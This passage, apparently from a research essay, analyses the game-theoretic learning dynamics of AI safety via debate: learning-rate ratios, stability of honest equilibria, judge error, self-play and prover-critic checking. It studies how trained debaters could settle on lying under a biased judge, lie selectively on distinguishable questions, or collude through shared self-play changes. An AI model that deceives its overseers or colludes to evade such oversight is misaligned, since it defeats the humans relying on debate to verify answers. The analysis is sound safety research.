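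A judge that learns alongside the debaters removes the protection altogether, even if all three rewards sum to zero. Letcher and colleagues point out that any game becomes zero-sum if one adds a player whose cost is minus the sum of the others' costs. Adding such a player, with no parameters of its own, to the runaway game gives a three-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium still repels.

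## A quadratic game whose stability depends on who learns faster

So far both players have learned at the same speed. In practice, developers set a learning rate for each network, and near some fixed points the balance between the two rates determines whether play converges or leaves. The learning-rate ratio τ is how many times faster player 2 learns than player 1. Gradient play then follows

dx/dt = −∂f₁/∂x,  dy/dt = −τ ∂f₂/∂y,

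which multiplies player 2's rows of J by τ. The fixed points and the Nash equilibria stay where they are, but the eigenvalues change.

### Leader–follower equilibria

Many training problems have an order of play, which the definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't include. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the example of adversarial training, where one player picks a classifier and the other then picks the noise that damages it most.

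Suppose a leader chooses x to minimise f(x, y), and a follower then chooses y to maximise it. Let φ(x) be the maximum of f(x, y) over y, which is the value of f after the follower replies. A pair (x\*, y\*) is a leader–follower equilibrium if y\* maximises f(x\*, y) and x\* minimises φ(x). The follower's condition is the same as at a Nash equilibrium, but the leader's is weaker. The leader may be able to lower f by changing x while y stays at y\*, as long as the follower's reply would bring f back to at least its original value.

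Some games have leader–follower equilibria but no Nash equilibrium. Jin and colleagues use the example f(x, y) = sin(x + y), which has the same curvature in x as in y, so it never curves upward in x and downward in y at the same point. Every point with x + y = π/2 is a leader–follower equilibrium, because the y player can respond to any x by making f equal 1.

### The worked game

Let x minimise and y maximise

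f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy − y²/2.

The derivatives are −2x + 2y in x and 2x − y in y, and both are zero only at the origin. If y stays at 0, player 1's cost is −x², which falls in both directions, so the origin is not a Nash equilibrium. But y's best reply to x is y = 2x, which leaves x with the cost

φ(x) = −x² + 4x² − 2x² = x².

This has its minimum at 0, so the origin is a leader–follower equilibrium with x leading. It is not one with y leading, because x could then lower its cost without limit, whatever y chose.

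With y learning τ times faster, J becomes (−2, 2; −2τ, τ). Its trace is τ − 2 and its determinant is −2τ + 4τ = 2τ. The determinant is always positive, so stability depends on the sign of the trace. Play moves away from the origin if τ is below 2 and converges to it if τ is above 2. At τ = 2 the eigenvalues are ±2i and play circles the origin.

The threshold comes from the follower's delay. The gap between y and its best reply is e = 2x − y, and player 1's gradient is 2x − 2e. When e = 0, this is the slope of φ(x) = x², so player 1 descends its true cost as leader without having to anticipate player 2's reply. A lag biases the gradient, and if x is positive and e exceeds x, the gradient is negative and player 1 moves away from zero. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) describes the same bias in neural networks, where the final layer is the follower and the earlier layers lead.

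At τ = 1, y turns x back too late, so each full turn around the origin increases the distance from it about elevenfold. At τ = 4, each turn reduces the distance to about 9% of what it was. The pinned game also has a threshold, at τ = 1/2, because its trace is 2τ − 1. Its origin attracts at equal learning rates but would repel if y learned less than half as fast as x.

### Local minimax points and the limit of a fast follower

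For neural networks, nobody can compute φ, since that would mean finding the best reply among all possible parameters. Jin and colleagues therefore define a local version. A point (x\*, y\*) is a local minimax point if, for every small enough δ and all x and y within δ of x\* and y\*,

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ max f(x, y′) over all y′ within h(δ) of y\*,

where h is some function that goes to zero with δ. The function h allows the follower to move further than the leader. In the worked game y's best reply is twice as far out as x, and h(δ) = 2δ satisfies the definition.

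Second derivatives give a practical test. A fixed point is a strict local minimax point if f curves strictly downward in y and the matrix

f_xx − f_xy (f_yy)⁻¹ f_yx

is positive definite. This matrix is the curvature of the leader's cost after the follower has replied. In the worked game it equals −2 + 4 = 2, the second derivative of x².

Local minimax points can miss the leader's best choice overall. Jin and colleagues' example is f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, where the leader chooses x to minimize f and the follower chooses y to maximize it. If y ranges from −2π to 2π, the leader's best choice is x = 0, because the follower's best reply is near π when x is positive and near −π when x is negative. But at (0, π) the gradient in x is 0.2π, so gradient play moves away. The leader's optimum depends on the follower being able to jump between these two distant replies, and small gradient steps cannot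 make that jump.

Jin and colleagues proved that as τ goes to infinity, the points that attract gradient play are exactly the strict local minimax points, except in degenerate cases where y's curvature matrix is singular. No single finite ratio τ is large enough for every game. In the family −(a/2)x² + bxy − (c/2)y², with a and c positive and b² > ac, the origin is a leader–follower equilibrium but attracts play only if τ > a/c, and a/c can be arbitrarily large.

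For any given equilibrium, however, a finite ratio is enough. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, show that a non-degenerate fixed point attracts play at all ratios above some finite τ\* if and only if it is a strict leader–follower equilibrium. As τ grows, some eigenvalues of J approach the curvatures of the leader's cost after the follower's reply, and the rest grow like τ times the follower's curvatures. Both groups are positive exactly when the second-derivative test holds. In the worked game at τ = 100, the eigenvalues are about 2.1 and 95.9.

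Fiez and Ratliff also show how to compute τ\*. As τ changes, the point can gain or lose stability only when an eigenvalue of J reaches the imaginary axis. That eigenvalue can't be zero at a non-degenerate point, so it must belong to a pair ±bi, which sums to zero. They therefore build a matrix whose eigenvalues are the pairwise sums of the eigenvalues of J, set its determinant to zero, and take the largest positive τ that solves the equation. With one parameter per player, this is the same as setting the trace of J to zero. In general, it requires the eigenvalues of a matrix with as many rows as the product of the two players' parameter counts, which is infeasible for large networks.

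A fast follower also destabilises attracting points that are not equilibria in this sense. In the game x² + 2xy + y²/2, part of an example by Fiez and Ratliff, the origin puts the y player at a minimum of the payoff it is trying to maximise. The trace is 2 − τ and the determinant is 2τ, so the origin attracts when τ is below 2 and repels when τ is above 2, the reverse of the worked game. These results hold only locally.

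### How large the ratio should be

Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, found a bound on the learning-rate ratio that depends on only two numbers. Let L be an upper limit on the size of each block of second derivatives at the equilibrium, μ the follower's smallest own curvature, and κ = L/μ. Near a strict leader–follower equilibrium, every learning-rate ratio above κ gives convergence if the steps are small enough. The bound cannot be improved without further information about the game, because every ratio up to κ fails in the game −(L/2)x² + Lxy − (μ/2)y². Setting L = 2 and μ = 1 gives the worked game.

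The bound depends heavily on how much the follower's payoff curves in its flattest direction. If that curvature is a hundredth of the size of the largest second derivatives, the guarantee requires a ratio above 100. If it is zero, the bound gives no guarantee at any finite ratio.

A very large ratio also has a drawback. The follower's own curvature limits its step size, so in practice a larger ratio means a slower leader. The table shows this for the worked game when both players update at once and y's step size is fixed at 0.5.

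| τ | Eigenvalues of J | With very small steps | With y's step size at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1 ± i√7)/2 | Repels | Distance grows 41% a step |
| 2 | ±2i | Circles | Distance grows 12% a step |
| 3 | (1 ± i√23)/2 | Attracts | Circles |
| 4 | 1 ± i√7 | Attracts | Distance halves in about 10 steps |
| 10 | 4 ± 2i | Attracts | Distance halves in about 3 steps |
| 20 | 2.6 and 15.4 | Attracts | Distance halves in about 10 steps |
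| 100 | 2.1 and 95.9 | Attracts | Distance halves in about 66 steps |

Li and colleagues prove that once the ratio is at least 2κ, the number of steps needed grows in proportion to it. In their experiments on random quadratic games with four parameters per player, learning with a ratio well below 2κ converged faster than with 2κ in one game and diverged in another.

Experiments with generative adversarial networks have not found one best ratio of learning rates. Li and colleagues trained image generators on handwritten digits and small photographs. Equal learning rates worked well, and cutting the generator's rate by a factor of ten or a hundred made training slower and the final fit worse. Fiez and Ratliff, using photographs of objects and faces, found that a faster discriminator could improve training, but the benefit depended on how strongly they regularised it. They also warn that a follower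 that settles too quickly can leave the leader with almost no gradient. The worst-case ratio κ is therefore a poor guide to the best setting for a particular pair of networks.

### Equilibria that do not depend on the ratio

A differential Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game needs no fast follower. Chasnov and colleagues prove that it attracts gradient play at every τ > 0. They reduce the problem to two-by-two matrices, whose trace and determinant remain positive when τ changes. The cancellation argument for equal learning rates also covers this case if one measures the gap by ½‖x‖² + ‖y‖²/(2τ), which gives less weight to the faster player. With C₁ and C₂ again the players' own curvature matrices, play near the equilibrium satisfies

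d/dt [½‖x‖² + ‖y‖²/(2τ)] = −xᵀC₁x − yᵀC₂y.

The right side is again negative away from the equilibrium.

In a zero-sum debate before a fixed judge, an honest equilibrium of this kind is stable no matter which debater learns faster. If honest play is only a leader–follower equilibrium, a developer could make it unstable by lowering the follower's learning rate late in training, without changing any reward. The developer might not see this from the nominal learning rates, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each parameter.

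Raising the ratio does not stabilize every unstable equilibrium. In the runaway game the determinant is −3τ, so the origin repels at every ratio. An equilibrium of a potential game attracts at all ratios or at none, because the game's Jacobian is symmetric and multiplying some of its rows by a positive number does not change how many of its eigenvalues are negative. Chasnov and colleagues write that such equilibria are not robust to changes in learning rates in general, but the ratio does not cause their instability.

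In other general-sum games, a faster player 2 can destabilise a Nash equilibrium. Suppose player 1 controls x₁ and x₂, player 2 controls y, and both minimise

f₁ = x₁²/2 + 3x₂²/2 + 2x₁y + 7x₂y,  f₂ = y²/2 − x₁y + x₂y.

The origin is a differential Nash equilibrium. It attracts play when both players learn at the same rate, but repels it once y learns more than about 2.27 times as fast as the other player. Speeding up one player is therefore a remedy for zero-sum games that can fail in other games, and extra reward terms in a debate can remove the justification for it by making the game no longer zero-sum.

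The ratio of learning rates can also affect which of several equilibria play reaches. Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues observe in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* that unequal rates distort the paths of play, and suggest that this tends to produce outcomes better for the slower player. If a debate game has both an honest and a dishonest attracting equilibrium, changing the learning rates could therefore change which one play reaches from the same starting point.

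### Alternating updates and extra follower steps

Developers can give the follower more time without changing the learning rates. With alternating updates, the players take turns and each responds to the other's newest parameters. In the worked game, let α be the step size for x and β the step size for y, so that τ = β/α. For β up to 0.5, play converges under these conditions:

- with simultaneous updates, if τ > 2 + 2β;
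- with alternating updates, if τ > 2 − 2β.

At β = 0.5 the thresholds are 3 and 1. Alternation acts like a higher ratio because y responds to the updated x. The benefit disappears as the steps shrink, since both thresholds approach 2. Which player moves first in each round doesn't matter, because the same sequence of turns follows.

Taking several follower steps per leader step has a stronger effect. Jin and colleagues note that, for small steps, taking γ follower steps per leader step is essentially the same as setting the ratio to γ. In the worked game with α = β = 0.1, one x step followed by k y steps multiplies areas in the plane of x and y by 1.2 × 0.9ᵏ. With one y step this factor is 1.08 and play spirals outward, but with two it is 0.972 and play spirals inward. With very many y steps, y reaches its best reply each time, so x descends x². The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep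 Representation Learning* (2026) notes the drawback that T follower steps require computing T + 1 gradient steps for each leader update.

Alternation also helps at ordinary Nash equilibria, where the difficulty is rotation. In the spiral game, simultaneous play diverges at a step size of 0.5, but alternating play with the same step size halves the distance to the equilibrium each round on average. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version for zero-sum games in which both players' costs curve strictly upward. If κ is now the largest second derivative divided by the smallest own curvature of either player, the number of rounds needed near the equilibrium grows like κ with alternating updates and like κ² with simultaneous ones. In the game with costs xy and −xy, alternating play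 stays bounded for step sizes below 2, while simultaneous play spirals outward.

Recent work extends these results to games where players randomise between a fixed set of options. Nan and Iyengar (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, proved that if such a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every option, the players' average strategies under alternating updates approach equilibrium with an error of order 1/T after T rounds. Their numerical analysis suggests that the error shrinks only as 1/√T under simultaneous updates. *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* (2026) removes the condition on the equilibrium, extending the guarantee to every finite two-player zero-sum game. Both guarantees apply to averages over time, so the current strategies may keep cycling. This seriously limits their use for debate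 training, because developers deploy the final model, not an average of the strategies it played during training.

When the players use momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, alternating their updates can also decide whether play converges. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025) reports games in which alternating updates converge and simultaneous updates diverge with the same step size and momentum. But alternating helps only if the players' moves affect each other's gradients. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) constructs hard games where the leader's gradient is zero along the initial path, so the players take the same steps there under either update order.

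### When the leader must anticipate the reply

In a zero-sum game, a leader that follows its own gradient against a fully adapted follower also descends φ. This can fail in general-sum games. Suppose the leader chooses x to minimise x²/2 + y, and the follower chooses y to minimise (y − x)²/2. The follower's best response is y = x, so a leader that accounted for this would minimise x²/2 + x and choose x = −1, for a cost of −½. A leader that follows its own gradient treats y as fixed and goes to x = 0, for a cost of 0, however fast the follower learns.

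To reach x = −1, the leader has to include the follower's reaction in its gradient. *Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2026) does this without computing the reaction. Each player varies its parameters slightly and measures its own loss. If the follower adapts quickly enough, the leader's measurements include the follower's reaction, and play approaches the leader–follower equilibrium. If the players' speeds are scaled differently, the same rule approaches the Nash equilibrium. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers deep reinforcement learning, drops the reaction term and relies on a faster follower. Each update is simpler and takes less computation, but the leader no longer anticipates the follower's reaction.

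Researchers also use two learning speeds to train language models on human preferences. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this training as a zero-sum leader–follower game and proves convergence for the average of the models over training, but gives no comparable rate for the final model. Anyone who trains a prover against a verifier, or one debater against another, must also choose which one leads.

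## A one-claim debate in which honesty is strictly better

The equilibria in the games so far were at interior points, where the gradients are zero. A fully honest debater is at the edge of its strategy space, because it cannot lie with a probability below zero. Stability there depends on how much a debater loses by lying.

Consider two debaters who argue about a single claim. Debater 1 is honest with probability p and debater 2 with probability q. When an honest debater faces a liar, the honest one receives g and the liar −g. When both are honest or both lie, each receives 0. Debater 1's expected payoff is

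gp(1 − q) − gq(1 − p) = g(p − q),

and debater 2's is the negative of this. The payoff margin g is what a debater loses by lying instead of being honest. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a margin of 0.2 means that an honest debater beats a liar 60% of the time. The margin is an assumption here, whereas the designers of some debate protocols try to guarantee one.

If g is positive, each debater does better by being honest whatever the other does. The point p = q = 1 is therefore a strict equilibrium, meaning that a debater who deviates alone does worse. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that a learner may treat other players as part of a fixed environment only while those players do not change. In this game, treating the opponent as fixed does no harm even if the opponent changes, because the gain from honesty is g at every value of q. The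 debaters' strategies therefore cannot cycle or drive each other away from the equilibrium.

### A test for equilibria at the edge

The vector of cost gradients is ω = (−g, −g) everywhere, so J is the zero matrix. Since ω is never zero, the eigenvalue test has no fixed point to examine. Play stops at (1, 1) only because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Such constraints can also destroy stability. In *Agentic Markets*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) give an example of a point that attracts play from everywhere until a constraint is added, which makes play slide along the boundary away from that point.

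Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games*, provide a test that works at an edge. Let v be the vector of the players' own payoff gradients at the point. The point passes if there is some m > 0 such that

v·z ≤ −m‖z‖

for every direction z in which the players can move without leaving the strategy space. In other words, every deviation must lose, and at a rate that does not vanish for small deviations. From (1, 1) the debaters can move only in directions z = (−a, −b) with a and b at least zero. Since v = (g, g),

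v·z = −g(a + b) ≤ −g√(a² + b²),

so the test holds with m = g.

The margin keeps play at the honest equilibrium, as curvature does at an interior one, but it penalises small errors more heavily. If a player's loss has curvature 1, a deviation of 0.01 raises that loss by 0.00005. With a margin of 0.2, lying 1% of the time raises it by 0.002, which is 40 times as much.

### How the parameters set the speed of return

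A network usually represents p through a number θ, called a logit, which the softmax function converts into p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Full honesty corresponds to an infinite θ, so training approaches it but never reaches it.

Plain policy gradient moves θ along the derivative of the payoff, which is gp(1 − p). The conversion from θ to p contributes the same factor again:

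dθ/dt = gp(1 − p),  dp/dt = gp²(1 − p)².

Natural gradient corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. Here it divides the gradient by p(1 − p), which leaves

dθ/dt = g,  dp/dt = gp(1 − p).

This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average payoff. For honesty, that advantage is g(1 − p). *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that, for softmax weights in general, plain gradient ascent comes close to the replicator equation and natural gradient ascent recovers it.

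Suppose g = 0.2 and a debater starts at p = 0.5, where θ = 0. At p = 0.99, θ is ln 99, or about 4.595. Under replicator dynamics θ rises at the constant speed g, so reaching p = 0.99 takes 4.595/0.2, or about 23 units of time.

For plain policy gradient, 1/(p(1 − p)) equals 2 + e^θ + e^(−θ). Hence g dt = (2 + e^θ + e^(−θ)) dθ, and integrating from θ = 0 gives

gt = 2θ + e^θ − e^(−θ).

At θ = ln 99 the right side is 9.19 + 99 − 0.01 = 108.18, so t is about 541. With a step size of 0.01, replicator dynamics takes about 2,300 steps and plain policy gradient about 54,100.

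| Learning rule | dp/dt | Time from 0.5 to 0.99 | Time from 0.99 to 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient on p itself | g | 2.45 | 0.045 |
| Replicator (natural gradient) | gp(1 − p) | 23 | 12 |
| Softmax, one logit per option | 2gp²(1 − p)² | 270 | 2,262 |
| Softmax, a single logit | gp²(1 − p)² | 541 | 4,523 |

The third row describes a network that has separate logits for honesty and lying. Both logits move, so their difference grows twice as fast.

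All four rules lead to honesty, but their speeds near it differ greatly. The probability of lying falls like e^(−gt) under replicator dynamics, but only like 1/(gt) with a single softmax logit. With 1 − p and 1 − q as the gaps, J at the honest equilibrium has the margin g on its diagonal under replicator dynamics, so the margin is the eigenvalue. Under softmax policy gradient the eigenvalues are zero, so the linear test cannot show that the equilibrium is attracting.

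The same factor slows a debater that has to unlearn a lie. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, demonstrated the problem in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. The researchers measured each learner's regret, its shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight. Regret stayed nearly constant for Hedge, a discrete-time relative of the replicator equation. Softmax policy gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and it grew in proportion to the number of rounds after the researchers added an option that always forfeits. Their remedy is a one-line change to the update that skips the gradient through the softmax.

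Suppose a flawed judge has trained a debater down to p = 0.01, and the developer then repairs the judge, restoring a margin of 0.2. The debater then takes 46 time units to reach p = 0.99 under replicator dynamics and about 1,080 under plain policy gradient with a single logit. A developer who sees little improvement soon afterward could wrongly conclude that the repair failed.

### Strict equilibria and learning in finite games

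Theorems connect strictness to stability in any game with finitely many players and options, for a family of learning rules called follow-the-regularised-leader. Under these rules, each player keeps a running total of what each option would have earned, and plays the mix of options that maximises the mix's expected total minus a penalty. An entropy penalty gives the replicator equation in continuous time, and a quadratic penalty gives a form of projected gradient ascent.

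*No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) proved that only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable under these rules. Earlier work had shown that strict equilibria are stable under several of them. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (2023) recounts that, under the replicator equation, an equilibrium of any game is asymptotically stable if and only if it is strict.

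The proof by Flokas and colleagues shows that learning preserves volume in the space of scores, so a cloud of starting scores can change shape but cannot shrink. Strategies near an interior mixed equilibrium could converge to it only if the cloud shrank, so they cannot converge. Strategies can converge to a strict equilibrium because the scores can grow without limit as they do so. In the one-claim debate, the lead of honesty's score over lying's score grows at rate g. Two runs that start with leads of 0 and 1 stay 1 apart, but within 23 time units their probabilities of honesty rise from 0.50 and 0.73 to 0.990 and 0.996.

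Debaters in training see only the verdict on the argument they made, not what other arguments would have earned. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) extends the equivalence to discrete steps and to such limited feedback. Play that starts close enough to a strict equilibrium stays near it and converges to it with probability arbitrarily close to 1, and no other kind of equilibrium has this property. Convergence is not certain, because one very unlucky estimate may move play away from the equilibrium for good. The theorem also requires that the step sizes keep the noise under control and that any systematic bias in the feedback fade over time.

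Lotidis and colleagues dropped the requirement that step sizes shrink. With small constant steps and noisy but unbiased gradients, play that starts close enough to an equilibrium that passes their test converges to it with high probability, and with an entropy penalty it does so exponentially fast. At an interior equilibrium, persistent noise prevents exact convergence, though play may stay nearby. The result does not extend to every gradient method. Suppose a debater adjusts p directly and its estimates of g = 0.2 are 1.2 or −0.8 with equal probability. At p = 1, each low estimate lowers p by 0.8 times the step size. Score-based rules avoid this because they accumulate estimates, so when honesty has a large lead, an occasional low estimate has little or no effect on p.

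Developers often deliberately keep some randomness in a policy. Cianfanelli and Como (2023), in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, study players who move towards a softened best reply, and prove that strict equilibria are stable if the noise is low enough. In the one-claim debate, a softened best reply with noise level β is honest with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g/β)). At g = 0.2, this probability is about 98% for β = 0.05 and 73% for β = 0.2.

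Adding an entropy bonus of weight β to the reward has the same effect. It moves the resting point into the interior of the strategy space, where each debater's loss has curvature β/(p(1 − p)), so the ordinary Jacobian test applies again and the point is attracting. But the debaters then keep lying at a constant rate, which depends on the margin relative to the bonus.

### How much judge error honesty survives

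The sign of the margin depends on the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly favours lies, so that when a liar faces an honest debater, the liar receives b more than it should and the honest debater receives b less. Debater 1's payoff is then (g − b)(p − q), so the effective margin is g − b.

With g = 0.2 and b = 0.15, an honest debater still beats a liar 52.5% of the time, and honesty remains the strict equilibrium. But learning is four times slower. Going from p = 0.5 to 0.99 takes 92 time units under replicator dynamics and about 2,160 under plain policy gradient. With b = 0.25, the honest debater wins 47.5% of the time, and dishonesty becomes the strict equilibrium. Debaters who start at p = 0.99 then fall to 0.5 in the same 92 or 2,160 units. At b = g, honesty and dishonesty do equally well, and neither is a strict equilibrium.

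Because such a judge's bias does not fade, the theorem of Giannou and colleagues applies to the game with the judge's actual payoffs. If b exceeds g, the theorem implies that dishonesty, rather than honesty, is stable in that game. A strict equilibrium can be a bad outcome for the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, as So and Ma observe, learning can settle on mutual betrayal even though both players would be better off cooperating.

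A finite zero-sum debate cannot have strict equilibria at both honesty and dishonesty. In any two-player zero-sum game, if (a, b) and (c, d) are equilibria, then (c, b) is one too, with the same payoffs. Strategies a and c therefore earn the same payoff against b, which is impossible if (a, b) is strict and a differs from c. The same argument applies to b and d, so a strict equilibrium is the only equilibrium. Debates between neural networks may still have several local equilibria, because small changes to a network may not reach every strategy.

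Lotidis and colleagues call an equilibrium strategically robust if it remains an equilibrium in every sufficiently similar game, where similar means that the players' gradients are close everywhere. Similar payoffs are not enough, because a tiny change in payoffs can change the gradients a lot. They prove that the robust equilibria are exactly those that pass their edge test.

Their construction can be applied to the one-claim debate by subtracting ε·exp(−2g(1 − p)/ε) from debater 1's payoff. This term never exceeds ε, but its slope at p = 1 is 2g, so debater 1's gradient there changes from g to −g and full honesty is no longer its best choice. The best choice moves only slightly, to p = 0.9983 when g = 0.2 and ε = 0.001. In general, if no payoff changes by more than ε, the best reply moves away from full honesty by at most 2ε/g, because lying more often than that would lower the original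 payoff by more than the changes could offset.

A judge who scores single arguments cannot create this distortion, because the expected payoff is linear in p. Honest play remains stable under any judge error that changes each debater's gradient by less than g. But when debaters can vary their arguments continuously, the judge may have a weak preference with a steep slope, such as a small bonus for slightly overstating one's confidence.

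The edge test also requires a loss in every direction, so a positive average margin is not enough. Suppose the margin is 0.2 on 95% of questions and −0.1 on the other 5%, and the debater can tell the two groups apart. The average margin is 0.185, but the debater has a separate probability of honesty for each group and gains by lying in the second.

This may not show up in training for a long time. If the debater starts at p = 0.5 on the first group, plain policy gradient with a single logit raises p to 0.99 in about 570 time units. If it starts at p = 0.99 on the second group, p takes about 21,600 units to fall to 0.5, because those questions contribute little to the gradient and the margin is smaller. The same logic applies to different lies on a single question, where the relevant margin is honesty's margin over the most successful lie the debater can find.

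### When the direction of incentives is enough

Some predictions require only the sign of each margin. A preference graph has a node for every combination of the players' options and an arrow for every change by one player that does not reduce that player's payoff. In the one-claim debate, an arrow leads from "both lie" to each of the two combinations with one liar, and from each of those to "both honest". No arrow leaves "both honest", so it is a strict equilibrium.

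*What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) examines how far such graphs determine how learning behaves. In a game without ties, the region of all strategies that use only a given subset of each player's options is asymptotically stable under follow-the-regularised-leader exactly when no arrow leads out of it. If the game also has a path of arrows from every node to a pure equilibrium, the smallest attractors of rules such as the replicator equation are exactly the strict equilibria. The one-claim debate meets both conditions, so the honest equilibrium is its only smallest attractor.

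The graph can be misleading for sets of nodes that do not arise from restricting each player's options separately. Abbadi and colleagues construct a game with three players and two options each in which no arrow leaves a set of nodes, yet play that starts arbitrarily close to the corresponding region moves away. No player gains by deviating out of the set at any of its nodes, but when two of the players mix between their options, the third gains by leaving. In another set of examples, four games have the same graph and differ in only one payoff, but play ends in different regions.

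They also give a sufficient condition on the payoffs. The region attracts play under rules such as the replicator equation if, for every node inside the set and every node outside it, the sum of what each player would gain by switching alone to its part of the outside node is negative. At the honest equilibrium, the sum for a move to "both lie" is −2g.

These examples matter for debates in which the judge also learns, since two debaters and a judge form a three-player game. The graph is more informative when the judge is fixed and the rewards are zero-sum. *Preference graphs* (2025) reports that in zero-sum games the graph fully determines the single attractor of the replicator equation. The graph still does not show how fast play approaches that attractor, because a margin of 0.001 produces the same arrows as a margin of 0.2.

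### Self-play with one network

Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters by self-play, in which one network can argue both sides. Let F(θ, φ) be the payoff to a debater with parameters θ against one with parameters φ. The game is symmetric and zero-sum if F(θ, φ) = −F(φ, θ). Assigning the sides at random gives any zero-sum debate this form, because any advantage of speaking first then cancels out on average.

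Self-play updates θ along the gradient of F with respect to its first argument, holding the opposing copy fixed. Differentiating through both copies would give a zero gradient, because F(θ, θ) is zero for every θ.

Let M be the matrix of cross-derivatives, with entries Mᵢⱼ(θ, φ) = ∂²F/∂θᵢ∂φⱼ. Differentiating both sides of the symmetry condition gives

Mᵢⱼ(θ, φ) = −Mⱼᵢ(φ, θ).

When the two copies are equal, M is therefore antisymmetric. Let C be the curvature of the debater's cost −F in its own parameters. The Jacobian for the shared network is J = C − M. As before, the antisymmetric part drops out, which leaves

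vᵀJv = vᵀCv.

A symmetric interior equilibrium at which the cost curves strictly upward therefore attracts self-play. For example, let a network with two parameters x₁ and x₂ face a copy with parameters y₁ and y₂, at a cost of

½(x₁² + x₂²) − ½(y₁² + y₂²) + 2(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁).

Self-play then has J = (1, 2; −2, 1), the same matrix as the spiral game.

Training two separate networks at equal rates leads to the same conclusion about stability in a symmetric zero-sum game. Their joint Jacobian has C in both diagonal blocks and −M in both off-diagonal blocks. If both networks move by v, C − M determines their response. If one moves by v and the other by −v, C + M determines it. C + M is the transpose of C − M, so it has the same eigenvalues.

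Once extra rewards break the zero-sum structure, an equilibrium can be stable under one training method and unstable under the other. In the runaway game, the players move away from the equilibrium along x = −y, which a single network cannot do because its copies always have equal parameters. Under self-play J is 3, so the equilibrium is stable. If the interaction terms change from 2xy to −2xy, J becomes −1 and both copies move away together, each lowering its own cost. Self-play therefore prevents instabilities in which the debaters specialise in different ways, but it still allows them to collude by changing in the same way.

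These derivations require an interior equilibrium. At the edge, strictness determines stability instead, and self-play in the one-claim debate follows the same equations for p as before. The corresponding concept for a single population in evolutionary game theory is evolutionary stability. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, either T earns less than S against S, or the two earn the same against S but T earns less than S against T. The second case cannot occur in a symmetric zero-sum game. If T ties with S against S, then T earns 0 against S, so S also earns 0 against T, which is what T earns against itself. Evolutionary stability is therefore equivalent to strictness in these games.

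The theorems on follow-the-regularised-leader do not cover plain softmax policy gradient. Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) analysed the average motion of that algorithm in *On the Evolutionary Dynamics of Soft-Max Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Games*. According to *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), they proved that evolutionarily stable strategies are asymptotically stable under it in symmetric games. A strict honest equilibrium in a symmetric zero-sum debate therefore attracts plain policy gradient too, although slowly.

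The win rate in self-play stays at 50% whether the network is becoming more honest or less, so developers cannot use it to track this progress. They can learn more by playing the current network against an earlier version. With a margin of 0.2, a debater at p = 0.9 beats one at p = 0.5 about 54% of the time, so it takes many debates to distinguish the two. A rising win rate against earlier versions shows only that the network is getting better at winning under this judge. If the judge favoured lies, the win rate would also rise as the network became less honest.

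## A debate in which checking is costly or goes unrewarded

In the one-claim debate, honesty is a strict equilibrium because each debater does better by being honest whatever the other does. In many other schemes, a prover answers a question and a critic decides whether to check the answer. The prover stays honest only because the critic checks, but once the prover stops lying, the critic gains nothing from checking.

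### The checking game

Suppose the prover lies with probability l and the critic checks with probability c. A check always exposes a lie and never flags an honest answer. Honesty earns the prover 0, an unchecked lie earns it t = 0.25, and a caught lie costs it 1. The prover's expected payoff is

l[(1 − c)t − c] = l(t − (1 + t)c) = l(0.25 − 1.25c).

Lying therefore pays when the critic checks less than 20% of answers and loses when it checks more. The critic receives the negative of this payoff, minus a cost k for each check:

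l(1.25c − 0.25) − kc.

A small increase in c changes the critic's payoff at the rate 1.25l − k, so checking pays only if l exceeds k/1.25.

### Free checking and the line of honest equilibria

If k = 0 and the prover never lies, the critic's payoff is zero at every c. The critic then has no reason to change c, and the prover has no reason to lie as long as c is above 0.2. Every pair with l = 0 and c above 0.2 is therefore an honest equilibrium. These equilibria form a line, and none of them is strict, because the critic can move along the line without lowering its payoff.

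Under the replicator equation, play follows

dl/dt = −l(1 − l)(1.25c − 0.25),  dc/dt = 1.25l · c(1 − c).

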